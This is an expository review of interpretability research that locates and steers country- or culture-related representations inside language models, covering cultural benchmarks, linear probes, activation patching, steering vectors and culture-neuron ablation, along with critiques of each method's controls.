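# Locating and steering culture-specific representations inside language models

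## What counts as culture in these studies, and how researchers look inside a model

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts the next word or word-piece (token). To do this, it turns the text into long lists of numbers and transforms them layer by layer. Interpretability research studies those numbers, and one young branch of it looks among them for parts related to a particular country or culture, such as single units or directions in the space that the numbers span. Researchers then alter these parts and check whether the model's answers change. For example, when asked for a likely first name, the model might now give a Turkish name instead of an American one.

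This work matters in practice because models tend to give American or generally Western answers to users elsewhere. It also raises the question of whether models represent "culture" in a definite form, or whether it is a pattern that appears because researchers chose certain prompts, datasets and scores.

Researchers were late to study culture by looking inside models. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda et al., 2024) reviewed more than 90 papers published between 2020 and 2024 and found no study of culture that examined a model's internal states. Nearly all the papers compared a model's answers under different prompts.

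### Turning culture into something countable

None of the 90 papers explicitly defined culture. Instead, their datasets represented it through proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for something hard to measure. Adilazuarda and colleagues sort these into demographic proxies, which identify a group of people by region, language, religion or age, and semantic proxies, which identify a subject such as food, kinship terms, etiquette or values. Every study needs both kinds. A study of festivals in one country, for example, combines a subject with a region. Among the 90 papers, 37 used region as the demographic proxy, 35 used language and 17 used both.

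A country label is convenient because it is short, censuses and surveys already use it, and a classifier can be trained to predict it. Language is even more convenient, since translating a prompt is easy, but it is a poorer guide to culture. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, argue that a model's skill in a language does not necessarily align it with the values of the people who speak it. A model's knowledge of countries that share a language can also differ. In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked the older model GPT-4 questions in Korean about everyday life, and its scores for North and South Korea differed by 31.63 percentage points.

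Even when researchers define culture, their datasets can differ greatly from the definition. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) define culture as the beliefs, values, traditions and practices of a group. They call language a noisy proxy for culture but treat the two as closely associated in their analysis. Two of their four test sets consist of questions about which of two personal names, or which of two cities, is likelier "here". A model could answer all of these correctly and still be unable to answer questions about beliefs or values.

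Anthropologists distinguish between thin and thick descriptions of culture. A thin description records, from the outside, what people in a group do or believe. A thick description adds how those people explain it themselves and in what circumstances they do it. Nearly everything in the datasets below is thin, so researchers using them can at best locate a representation of culture in the thin sense inside a model.

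### The benchmarks and the survey

BLEnD, a dataset by Myung and colleagues, contains 52,600 question-and-answer pairs about daily life in 16 countries and regions, in 13 languages. The researchers wrote 500 question templates, such as one about common snacks for preschool children, and put the same questions to people from every country and region. In the multiple-choice version, the wrong options are answers from other countries, so a model has to tell the countries apart. Five people answered each question, and the most popular answer drew 3.16 of the five votes on average, so the answer treated as typical of a country is often the view of a modest majority.

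*CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) took the opposite approach and let people propose whatever they thought typical of their own culture. It has 1,696 questions covering 45 regions and 17 topics, and the mix of topics varies by country. Food accounts for 38.9 percent of the Italian questions, for example, and religion for 23.8 percent of the Israeli ones. The Easy version offers four options per question. The Hard version turns each option into a true-or-false question and gives credit only when all four answers are right. OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6 percent on the Easy version and about 61 percent on the Hard version of the same material. Part of the drop may come from word association. When Chiu and colleagues ignored the question and always picked the option whose embedding (a list of numbers that a separate model assigns to a piece of text) was closest to that of the country's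 name, they got 40.4 percent of the Easy version right, compared with 25 percent for blind guessing.

*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on etiquette. A language model wrote the roughly 2,600 short scenes, using the etiquette norms that the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource, gives for 75 countries. Each scene names no country and ends by asking whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. The model under test gets one of three hints: the country alone, the country with an abstract value such as hygiene in dining, or the rule itself ("avoid eating with your left hand").

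The World Values Survey (WVS) has asked people in over 120 countries about their social, political, economic, religious and cultural values, in successive waves since 1981, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey (WVS)* page. Many studies use its answers as the human reference, and many also use the Inglehart–Welzel map, which Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built from the survey. The map places each country on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how important religion is. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how far individuals plan their lives free of obligations to kin.

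Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, spell out the arithmetic. Ten indicators go in, among them happiness, trust in other people, the importance of God, national pride and whether abortion is justifiable. A statistical procedure, principal component analysis with a rotation of the axes, compresses each respondent's ten answers into two scores, PC1 and PC2. A rescaling then gives the map coordinates:

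survival to self-expression = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38

traditional to secular-rational = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01

A respondent with PC1 = 1 and PC2 = 0 is placed at (2.19, −0.01), and a country's position is the weighted average of its respondents' positions. World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) presents human belief systems as reducible to these two dimensions and describes the relative positions of countries as astoundingly stable from wave to wave. That stability makes the map attractive as a benchmark. The claim about belief systems is harder to accept, because Greco and colleagues calculate that the two components account for 39 percent of the variation in answers to those ten questions, which are a small part of the survey.

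Researchers can put the same questions to a model and plot it as if it were a country. *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models* (2024) reports that five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, were close to English-speaking and Protestant European countries when compared with national survey data in this way. Such placements can be fragile. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) records that a 2022 Google model gave divergent answers to near-equivalent wordings of one question.

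### Knowing what people do, and answering as they would

One of the norms in NormAd is that a guest in Egypt should leave a little food on the plate, as a sign of abundance and appreciation. A model that marks an emptied plate as a breach of Egyptian etiquette has some knowledge about Egypt. If a user asks for advice on table manners without naming a country, and the model recommends leaving a little food, it is answering as if it shared the norm. A model can reliably identify the breach but never recommend leaving food when no country is named.

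The literature distinguishes knowledge of a culture from agreement with its values, at least in its definitions. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), which surveys over 375 papers, lists three separate capabilities, which are cultural knowledge, the ability to predict how a population answers a value survey, and the ability to behave in agreement with a culture's values or to switch between cultures. In this setting, a model's "values" are patterns in its answers. Rao and colleagues state that models do not inherently possess human values, though their outputs may display knowledge of some values and an ability to reason with them.

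In practice, the distinction between cultural knowledge and values is not always clear. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues, 2025) uses BLEnD and CulturalBench to test knowledge, NormAd to test knowledge and values together, and WorldValuesBench, a dataset derived from the WVS, to test values. But its WorldValuesBench task gives the model a country and scores how close the model comes to the majority answer there, so it tests knowledge about values. It gives no direct evidence of how the model would answer on a user's behalf if nobody mentioned a country.

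A model can also contain cultural knowledge without using it by default. Veselovsky and colleagues report that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese for the colour of a pumpkin, and gave the locally correct answer, "green", only when the question named Japan.

### Inside the model

The models in these studies are transformers, which process a text through a stack of layers. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers. Every layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them, so that one running total travels from the bottom of the stack to the top at each token position. This running total is the residual stream. Yamamoto and colleagues write the step at layer l, for a single token, as

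h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

Here a(l) is the output of the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and f(l) is the output of the MLP, or feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. Activations are the numbers the model computes at a given layer and token while it processes a text.

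An MLP block contains many small units called neurons. Each neuron compares the incoming vector with a fixed pattern of weights and produces one number, its activation, which is large when the match is good. The activation multiplies a second fixed vector, the neuron's output vector, and the block adds the sum of these multiplied vectors to the residual stream. If a neuron's activation is 3, for example, the block adds three times that neuron's output vector. Recent models split the matching into two parts, one of which acts as a gate on the other, but the resulting activation still multiplies a fixed output vector. A "culture neuron" would be a neuron whose contribution matters for answers about a culture.

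A direction is a fixed vector in activation space along which some property is thought to vary. To measure how far an activation lies along a direction, researchers multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the products. Each neuron corresponds to a direction that involves only one unit, but a property can also vary along a direction that mixes thousands of units.

The simplest way to look for such a property is a linear probe. A researcher runs many texts through the model, stores the activations at one layer, and labels each with, for example, the country the text is about. The researcher then trains a simple classifier with one list of weights w and one constant b per country. For a new activation h, the classifier computes w·h + b for every country and picks the highest score. High accuracy on texts not used to train the classifier shows that a weighted sum of the activations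 can recover the label, but not that the model uses this information. For this reason, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes probing as correlational, not causal.

To get causal evidence, researchers must intervene on the model. In an ablation, they set chosen neurons or features to zero, or to another fixed value, and measure what the model can no longer do. Because ablating any part of the model may lower its score, the result means little without a random control that applies the same operation to the same number of randomly chosen neurons. Yamamoto and colleagues average this control over ten random draws.

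Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another instead of deleting it. Veselovsky and colleagues give the model an English prompt that asks for a common name "here" and offers (1) George and (2) Sergey. They also run a Russian translation, with the options labelled A and B. Then they copy the activation at the last token, after one chosen layer, from the Russian run into the English run. The different labels help show what the activation contained. If the English run produces the letter B, the activation already contained a finished answer. If it switches from 1 to 2, the activation carried over the preference for a Russian name but not the answer format. By repeating this at every layer, researchers can see at which layers the localized answer forms.

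### A steering vector, worked by hand

Steering adds a vector to the activations while the model is running. The usual recipe starts from contrast pairs, prompts that differ only in the property of interest. Call the set of prompts that have the property D+ and the set that lack it D−. At one layer, and usually at the last token, the steering vector v is the difference between the two average activations, and the intervention adds α times that vector to the activation h of a new prompt:

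v = mean(h on D+) − mean(h on D−)

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength. Real activations have thousands of components, but this invented example uses only two so that the calculation is easy to follow. The first component tracks a connection with Turkey, and the second tracks whether the text is in Turkish.

Let D− contain two English questions with activations (1, 1) and (1, 3). Let D+ contain the same questions with "I live in Turkey" in front, still in English, with activations (3, 1) and (5, 3). The averages are (1, 2) and (4, 2), so their difference is v = (3, 0). If a new English question has activation (1, 2), adding v with α = 1 moves the activation to (4, 2), the average for the prompts that mention Turkey. With α = 2 it moves to (7, 2), which is further along the first component than any prompt in either set, and the later layers may not respond sensibly there. A random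 control would add a different vector of length 3, such as (1.8, −2.4).

The pairs can also be built by translating the questions into Turkish instead of mentioning the country. If the translated questions have activations (4, 4) and (4, 6), their average is (4, 5) and v becomes (3, 3). At α = 1 the same new question moves to (4, 5). It moves as far along the Turkey component as before, but it also moves towards the Turkish language, and nothing in the formula indicates this. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the general problem that a direction computed from a finite set of contrast pairs may pick up other factors that occur together with the intended one. Veselovsky and colleagues use both kinds of pair, with versus without context and translated versus English, so the problem is relevant to research on culture.

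### Three claims in "culture is linearly represented"

Steering vectors rest on what researchers call the linear representation hypothesis, in its popular form the statement that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that this is a family of hypotheses and not a single one. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, add that the claim cannot be tested until somebody fixes the model, the place inside it, the feature and the dataset. They also separate the formation of a representation from its use by the rest of the model. Applied to culture, the phrase can carry at least these meanings:

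- **Readability.** A linear classifier can recover the country, or another cultural label, from activations, with an error below some stated limit.
- **Steerability.** Moving activations along one direction changes the model's behaviour in the way that the direction's name predicts.
- **Matching distances.** If each country gets a vector, for instance the average activation over texts about it, then countries whose populations differ more, say on the Inglehart–Welzel map, have vectors that lie further apart.

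Readability is close to what Lee and colleagues call representation formation, while steerability is a claim about how representations are used. Claims about distances come from a separate line of work. Lee and colleagues mention that Hewitt and Manning used a linear probe in 2019 to recover distances within a sentence's grammatical tree.

A probe may be able to read a culture label from a model's activations even when that information doesn't affect the model's behaviour. Texts about Nigeria contain words such as "Lagos", for example, and a probe can detect traces of those words in a layer's activations even if later layers don't use them. Steering can also work where probing fails. A vector computed from average activations may shift answers towards Turkey even though single prompts vary so much around those averages that a classifier often mislabels them. The vector may even act through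 a mechanism that ordinary text never triggers, such as directly raising the probability of Turkish names.

Neither property determines the distances between countries' vectors. A model could assign Norway the vector (1, 0, 0), Sweden (0, 1, 0) and Nigeria (0, 0, 1). A probe could tell the three apart without error, and if later layers respond to these components, adding the difference between two of the vectors would make the model treat one country as the other. Yet every pair is √2 apart, so Norway is as far from Sweden as from Nigeria.

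Distances between average vectors may match those on the map even when individual texts overlap too much for a classifier to separate them and the model's later layers don't use the arrangement. The match may also have little to do with values. Lee and colleagues list latitude and longitude among the properties represented linearly in the older Llama 2 and Pythia models, and neighbouring countries often share languages and history. A model that had learned only geography would still place Norway near Sweden. To attribute the match to culture, a study has to show that it remains after accounting for geography and language.

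A probe's accuracy also depends on how researchers label what they are looking for. Lee and colleagues recount a study of a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Probes trained to identify pieces as black or white reached only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the pieces as "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99 percent. The model represented the board linearly, but by whose turn it was rather than by colour. A probe for "country" could likewise perform poorly because the labels don't match the model's representation. Even if the probe performs well, the model could be representing countries, languages, or some coarser grouping that correlates with country.

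## Reading a country or nationality from a model's activations

A linear probe is the easiest way to find out whether a model's activations contain information about a country, because it needs only labelled texts and no changes to the model. But a probe that correctly outputs "Turkey" may be detecting the country's name, the Turkish language, the region, or a topic that often comes up in texts about Turkey. How well researchers can tell these possibilities apart depends on which texts they hold back for testing and what they compare the probe's score with.

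### Training a probe and choosing the comparisons

Suppose a researcher has one layer's activations for 1,000 short statements, 50 about each of 20 countries, taken either at the last token or averaged over all tokens. She sets aside 200 statements, fits the probe's weights to the other 800, and counts how many of the 200 it labels correctly. In cross-validation, she does this five times, setting aside a different fifth each time. Repeating the process at every layer gives a curve of accuracy by layer, which shows where the country is easiest to read.

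The researcher's choice of held-out statements affects what the test shows. If ten statements mention gelato and eight of them are in the training set, the probe can learn from the labels that gelato goes with Italy and apply this to the other two. If all ten are in the test set, the probe can succeed on them only if the model's activations for gelato already resemble those for other Italian things. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) take a similar precaution with a probe for a different property, keeping all items that share a social norm on the same side of the split.

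Random guessing among 20 equally common countries is right 5 percent of the time. A probe can easily beat that if the text contains a few telltale words. A stricter comparison is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses a count of each word in the text instead of the model's activations. If the classifier is 50 percent accurate and the probe is 53 percent accurate, the model's processing has added little to the information in the word counts.

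Another comparison checks the probe itself, which may be flexible enough to learn almost any labelling. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For their control they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such labels only by memorising them word by word. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the control labels:

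| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate, but the second learns random labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3 percent is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer looks best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 versus 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0).

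Many researchers now use a simpler version of the control task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a control task as giving random labels to inputs, but omits the essential rule that the same word always gets the same label. Without that rule, nothing the probe memorises carries over to the held-out examples, so it scores at chance however flexible it is, and "selectivity" is just accuracy minus chance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes trained on shuffled labels for a two-way task averaged between 49.8 and 50.2 percent.

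Hewitt and Liang's version has critics too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48 percent on random word tags, which would make it the least selective probe in a comparison where other tests indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task can come only from the probe. Activations contain the identity of the current word, so the model supplies some of the information needed for the task.

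In *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of probing, Belinkov recommends using baselines, control tasks and upper bounds together, according to the summary in Jackson, Li and Edelstein (2026), *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states*.

### Statements with the country's name removed

Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether a model's activations distinguish countries, in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*. They chose 22 countries that each had at least 500 statements in CANDLE, a collection of statements about cultures. For each country, they sampled 100 of these statements and had GPT-4.1 write roughly 100 more on less familiar customs, for a total of 4,334.

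CANDLE's statements all contain the country's name or a variant of it, so for the probing test a language model rewrote them to remove country names, nationality adjectives and place names. For example, "Canadian whisky is a type of alcohol that has a smooth style" became "This whisky is a type of alcohol that has a smooth style". Khanuja and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the residual stream at every layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B.

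The probe reached a macro-F1 of 53.2 percent, compared with 4.5 percent for guessing. Macro-F1 is the average of the countries' F1 scores, each of which combines the share of a country's statements that the probe identifies with the share of its predictions of that country that are correct. Macro-F1 was above 30 percent at every layer and generally rose in later layers.

No classifier can score perfectly because many customs belong to several countries. Khanuja and colleagues give the example "tea is popular". An example statement in their instructions to GPT-4.1, about avoiding the number four in lifts because of its association with death, fits China, Japan and South Korea. If 60 percent of the statements fit only one country and the other 40 percent fit four countries equally well, even an ideal classifier would get only 70 percent right, made up of the first 60 percent and a quarter of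 the other 40. The list of labels lowers the maximum score further because it includes England, Scotland and the United Kingdom as separate countries.

When the probe was wrong, it often predicted a neighbouring or culturally related country, which Khanuja and colleagues take as a sign that the model captures cultural similarity. But shared customs, or shared vocabulary about food and climate, would produce the same errors.

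The model's own contribution is harder to judge because the probe's accuracy is compared with chance. A sentence about maple syrup still mentions maple syrup after "Canada" is removed, and a bag-of-words classifier could learn that association from the labels. The early layers suggest that such associations contribute to the probe's accuracy, since it is already above 30 percent there, while activations still largely reflect individual words. The further rise in later layers is better evidence that the model combines words into a more country-specific representation, but it may also occur because information about individual words becomes easier for a linear probe to read.

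### Texts written under a named nationality

Jackson and colleagues report a much higher score in a simpler setting. They had Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, write 270 introductions to research articles, mostly on teaching academic English to engineers. They paired each of 45 prompt templates with six personas, three British and three Chinese, which also varied in role (student or postdoctoral researcher) and language of instruction. For each text, they averaged the activations over only the tokens the model generated. They then trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell British personas from Chinese ones.

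The probe was most accurate at layer 18 of 35, where it scored 96.8 percent in cross-validation and labelled all 54 texts in a separate test set correctly. Jackson and colleagues also examined the five-token stretches with the strongest signal in six sampled layers. The gap between British and Chinese scores was largest at layer 10 and next largest at layer 18, so the signal did not grow steadily through the network.

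They ran three checks:

- Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 49.9 percent. Jackson and colleagues subtract this from 96.8 and report a selectivity of 0.469, but the control is the shuffled kind, so the figure is accuracy minus chance.
- A classifier that saw only the words and word pairs of the generated texts, weighted by how distinctive they were, scored 37.1 percent in cross-validation and 46.3 percent on the test set.
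- Probes trained on one family of templates and tested on another scored between 58.9 and 93.3 percent, with five of the six combinations above 84.4.

The transfer between template families is the most informative check because it makes it unlikely that the probe depends on one set of topics. The word classifier scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, probably because of the dataset's design. Every template produces three British and three Chinese texts on the same topic. If one British text is held out and the other five are in the training set, the classifier has seen two British and three Chinese texts on that topic, so the topic words favor the wrong label. If this explains the low score, the classifier is a poor measure of how much nationality shows in the wording.

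A more serious problem is that the prompt included the persona. Excluding the prompt's tokens doesn't remove their influence, because attention carries information from earlier tokens into later ones. While the model writes about laboratory reports, its activations may still carry a trace of the word "Chinese" from the instructions, and the probe could be detecting that trace. None of the three checks would reveal this, because every template family includes the persona and the generated text doesn't mention it.

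Other results in the study fit this explanation. The same method recovered the persona's role with 94.0 percent accuracy and the language of instruction with 88.4 percent, so every part of the persona description could be read from the activations. But the finished texts showed no reliable difference between nationalities in sentence structure or in the use of hedges such as "perhaps". Hedges appeared in 6.6 percent of sentences from British personas and 8.3 percent from Chinese personas, a difference that could be due to chance.

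Jackson and colleagues interpret this as culturally distinct rhetoric inside the model that doesn't appear in its output. They point to the tokens with the strongest probe signal, where British texts had more hedges (3.4 against 2.3 percent) and Chinese texts had more modifiers before the noun (61.6 against 54.8 percent). These differences are small and only partly match human writing. British texts also had more boosters, words such as "clearly" that strengthen a claim, whereas an earlier comparison of journal abstracts found more of them in Chinese-medium journals.

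Researchers could separate the two explanations by feeding the finished introductions back into the model without the persona and applying the same probe. If accuracy stayed high, the signal would have to come from the text, but if it fell to chance, the original probe had been relying on the prompt.

### What changes when the prompt names the country

Arif and colleagues name the country on purpose and measure how the model's activations change. Their benchmark, CultureLens, has 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. Like NormAd, it takes its norms from the Cultural Atlas. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, extracted individual norms from each country's profile and wrote a situation and a question for each norm without mentioning the country. In one scenario, a guest hands the host a wrapped present at a birthday party, and the question is what the host should do with it. The Indonesian norm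 is to set the gift aside and open it later.

The researchers can add separate sentences that name the country, describe a relevant value, or state the norm, either correctly or falsely. The false versions test whether a model defers to a wrong claim. Three annotators checked samples and gave the scenarios an average of 4.79 out of 5 for how well they reflected the norms.

To see what the country's name does, Arif and colleagues ran each scenario with and without a sentence such as "This interaction takes place in Indonesia". They recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer begins, and called the difference the shift:

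size of shift = length of (h with country − h without country) ÷ length of (h without country)

A value of 0.4 means that naming the country moved the activation by 40 percent of its original length. Arif and colleagues averaged this value over each country's scenarios for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B. They measured it at one middle layer per model, which they had chosen beforehand using other scenarios.

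In all three models, naming the United States moved the activation less than naming any other country. The shift was 52, 54 and 73 percent of the average for the 70 countries outside the English-speaking group (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). Canada and the United Kingdom had among the four smallest shifts in every model. But New Zealand's shift was only the 31st smallest in Gemma, so the models' default is closer to American than to English-speaking in general.

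The further naming a country moved the activation, the more it also tended to bring the model's free-text advice into line with the documented norm, as judged by two other language models. The rank correlations across countries were 0.56 for Llama, 0.49 for Gemma and 0.65 for Qwen, where 1 means identical rankings. Without the five English-speaking countries they were 0.46, 0.40 and 0.59, so those countries don't account for the pattern.

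Arif and colleagues conclude that a model given no country already behaves as if it were in the United States. The small shifts and small gains for the United States together support this. However, the researchers measured each country's shift on that country's own scenarios, so the American figure reflects both the name and the kinds of situation in the American profile. Adding all 75 names in turn to the same scenarios would isolate the effect of the name. The results also describe only the size of the shift, not its direction, and Arif and colleagues note that the results don't establish cause.

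The same activations can be used to test matching distances, the claim that countries with more similar populations have more similar vectors. For each country, Arif and colleagues averaged the activations over its scenarios with the country named, then subtracted the average over all countries. They measured the distance between two countries as the angle between their vectors. The three models arranged the countries similarly, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.86 between their distances.

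For comparison, the researchers built a profile of each country from the World Values Survey, using average answers to 33 questions and the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The survey covered 43 of the countries, which make 903 pairs. Because neighbours tend to be similar in both measures, they also calculated the correlation after controlling for the distance between the two countries, whether they lie in the same world region, and whether they lie in the same subregion.

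| Correlation with survey distances | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| After removing geography | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.44 |

Geographic distance alone had a correlation of 0.25 with the survey distances. Llama's correlation of 0.34 and Gemma's of 0.28 are only slightly higher, while Qwen's is clearly higher. The choice of layer also makes a large difference. Llama reaches 0.51 at layer 8 and Gemma reaches 0.53 at layer 40, but Arif and colleagues report the lower figures as their main result because they had chosen those layers in advance. In every model, some agreement with the survey remains after removing geography, so the models' knowledge of where countries are doesn't fully explain it.

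### Name, language, geography or topic

A country's name could completely explain the persona result. It can't directly explain the Gemma-2-9B result, because the rewriting removed it, though names of dishes and festivals can identify a country almost as well. CultureLens includes the name by design, and its vectors may mostly reflect what each name appears alongside in ordinary text. For example, articles that mention Norway often mention Sweden too. Comparing the survey with vectors for country names alone, without a scenario, would show how much of the agreement doesn't depend on the model applying a norm.

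All three studies use English texts, so none of the probes or distances can depend on which language the model is reading. A country's own language can still affect the results indirectly. Australia and Canada are far apart but share English and much institutional history, and English-language sources describe them in similar ways. If a model and the survey both place them close together, correcting for geography doesn't remove that match, so it counts towards a cultural explanation even if shared language produced it. Arif and colleagues' correction would need to include measures of shared language, religion and wealth to rule this out.

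Topic is the hardest explanation to rule out, because differences in what people eat or celebrate are part of culture. But a dataset can also exaggerate these differences. The Italian questions in CulturalBench are disproportionately about food, so a probe could score above chance on them by predicting "Italy" whenever a question mentions a meal. CultureLens has a similar weakness, since each country's vector comes from different situations. Two countries' vectors may be close because their Cultural Atlas profiles both emphasize hospitality. Computing the same distances without naming the country would show how much the situations contribute.

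A control from research on step-by-step reasoning could help separate country from topic. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), the researchers suspected that their probes were reading a state's position in the chain of reasoning. They shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position, which preserved any link between position and label, and measured how much better the real probe did. A study of culture could shuffle country labels only among statements on the same topic. If food statements are more often Italian, they remain so after shuffling, and a probe trained on the shuffled labels can still use that link. The real probe's advantage over this one then measures information about the country beyond the mix of topics.

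To count as reading culture, a probe would have to beat both that control and a bag-of-words classifier on customs absent from its training data. The test texts would have to avoid naming a country, and so would any prompt before them. The probe should also work on translations of the texts and distinguish neighbouring countries that share a language, such as Germany and Austria. Khanuja and colleagues come closest to meeting these requirements on country names, Jackson and colleagues on unfamiliar prompts, and Arif and colleagues on geography.

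Even a probe that passed all these tests might be detecting nationality rather than culture, because all three studies give everyone in a country the same label. Customs also differ by region, religion and generation, so a probe for culture should be able to distinguish two communities within India, for example, and recognise a community whose customs span a national border.

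## Finding culture neurons and switching them off

To test whether a model uses the cultural information that a probe detects, researchers can ablate, or switch off, the neurons that seem tied to a culture. Two studies of language models have done this in detail. Both report culture neurons, but one locates them mainly in the upper layers and the other in the shallow to middle layers. Only one reports neurons shared across many cultures.

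### Neurons that fire for one culture

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, look for neurons that are active on text from one culture and mostly inactive on text from others. They adapt a method that Tang and colleagues developed in 2024 to find neurons specific to a language. A neuron counts as active on a token when its activation is above zero. For each neuron, the researchers calculate q(m), the share of tokens from culture m on which it is active. They divide each share by the sum of all the shares, so that the results add up to 1, and compute the entropy, a measure of how evenly the neuron's activity spreads over the cultures:

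q′(m) = q(m) ÷ (sum of q over all cultures)

CAPE = −(sum over all cultures of q′(m) × ln q′(m))

CAPE stands for culture activation probability entropy. Suppose a neuron is active on 50 percent of Persian tokens and on 2 percent of the tokens from each of five other cultures. Dividing each share by their sum, 0.60, gives a q′ of 0.833 for Persian and 0.033 for each of the others. The Persian term adds 0.15 to the entropy and the other five add 0.57 together, for a CAPE of 0.72. A second neuron, active on 30 percent of the tokens from every culture, has a q′ of 1/6 for each culture and a CAPE of ln 6, or 1.79, the highest possible value for six cultures. Only the first neuron is a candidate culture neuron, because its CAPE is low.

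A neuron active on only 0.5 percent of Persian tokens and 0.02 percent of the others would also score 0.72. Tang and colleagues therefore also require a neuron to be active often enough in at least one language. Namazifard and Galke then select the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy.

Their texts come from MUREL, a corpus of 85.2 million tokens that they assembled from 69 public datasets. It covers six cultures, each represented by one language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. The datasets include proverbs, idioms, poetry, fairy tales, social norms, dialects, slang and polite requests. The researchers also turned survey questions into statements such as "Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben" ("family is important in my life"). They used 10 million tokens per culture to find the neurons and another 100,000 per culture to test them.

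Because each culture in MUREL has its own language, a neuron that responds to Persian grammar looks the same as one that responds to Persian customs. To separate them, Namazifard and Galke repeat the entropy calculation on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language and treat the lowest-scoring 1 percent as language neurons. They remove each language's neurons from those of the matching culture and call the remainder "pure" culture neurons.

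The researchers applied this to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. On average, 56.7 percent of the culture neurons were pure. Culture neurons were most common in the upper layers, and Llama-2-7B had a second cluster near the bottom.

To test what the neurons do, the researchers set them to zero and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting the next token. Zeroing a culture's neurons raised perplexity mostly on that culture's own texts and had minimal effects on those of the other five cultures. In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing only the pure neurons produced about 76.3 percent of the increase from zeroing all the culture neurons. Zeroing the same number of random neurons had a negligible effect.

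Namazifard and Galke Poech first wrote in their abstract that culture neurons can be modulated independently of language neurons. In the version published in December 2025, they changed this to "largely independently".

### Culture, leftover language or genre

The subtraction may miss some language neurons because it uses a fixed cutoff. A neuron could fall just inside the lowest 1 percent on MUREL and just outside it on Wikipedia. It would then count as a pure culture neuron, although it is almost as specific to the language as to the culture.

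Genre is a bigger problem. MUREL contains many examples of slang, verse, apologies and first-person sentences, which are rare in Wikipedia articles. A neuron that responds to informal Persian would therefore be active on the Persian part of MUREL but rarely on Persian Wikipedia. The subtraction would not remove it, so it would count as pure even if it responded equally to chats about the weather and chats about a wedding custom.

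The mix of genres can also differ between languages. MUREL's sources include a corpus of German fairy tales, a collection of classical Chinese poems and a Chinese test of moral judgement. If the Chinese part contains more verse than the others, a neuron that responds to verse in any language may look specific to Chinese culture.

The survey statements raise a similar problem, because Namazifard and Galke treat each possible answer as a separate cultural statement. If MUREL contains both "family is important in my life" and "family is unimportant in my life" in German, only the language identifies the statements as German, and the pair doesn't show which view Germans tend to hold.

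A fairer subtraction would use language neurons identified from conversations, fiction and poetry as well as encyclopedia articles. A stricter test would use English questions about Iran. If pure Persian neurons represent Persian culture independently of the language, zeroing them should also make the model worse at answering those questions.

Yamamoto and colleagues ran a test of this kind. Using Namazifard and Galke's code, they identified neurons in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-3-12B, which developers have trained further to follow requests. The share of culture neurons that remained after the subtraction varied widely:

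| Culture | Culture neurons | Pure culture neurons | Pure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 412 | 60 | 15% |
| German | 477 | 80 | 17% |
| English | 1,059 | 644 | 61% |
| Persian | 718 | 264 | 37% |
| Russian | 810 | 221 | 27% |
| Chinese | 3,897 | 2,462 | 63% |

Zeroing all the culture neurons of one language raised perplexity most on text in that language, as in the original study. But zeroing only the pure neurons had little effect on perplexity, and zeroing either set didn't significantly change results on English questions from BLEnD, CulturalBench or NormAd. Yamamoto and colleagues suspect that most of the neurons found with MUREL are really language neurons.

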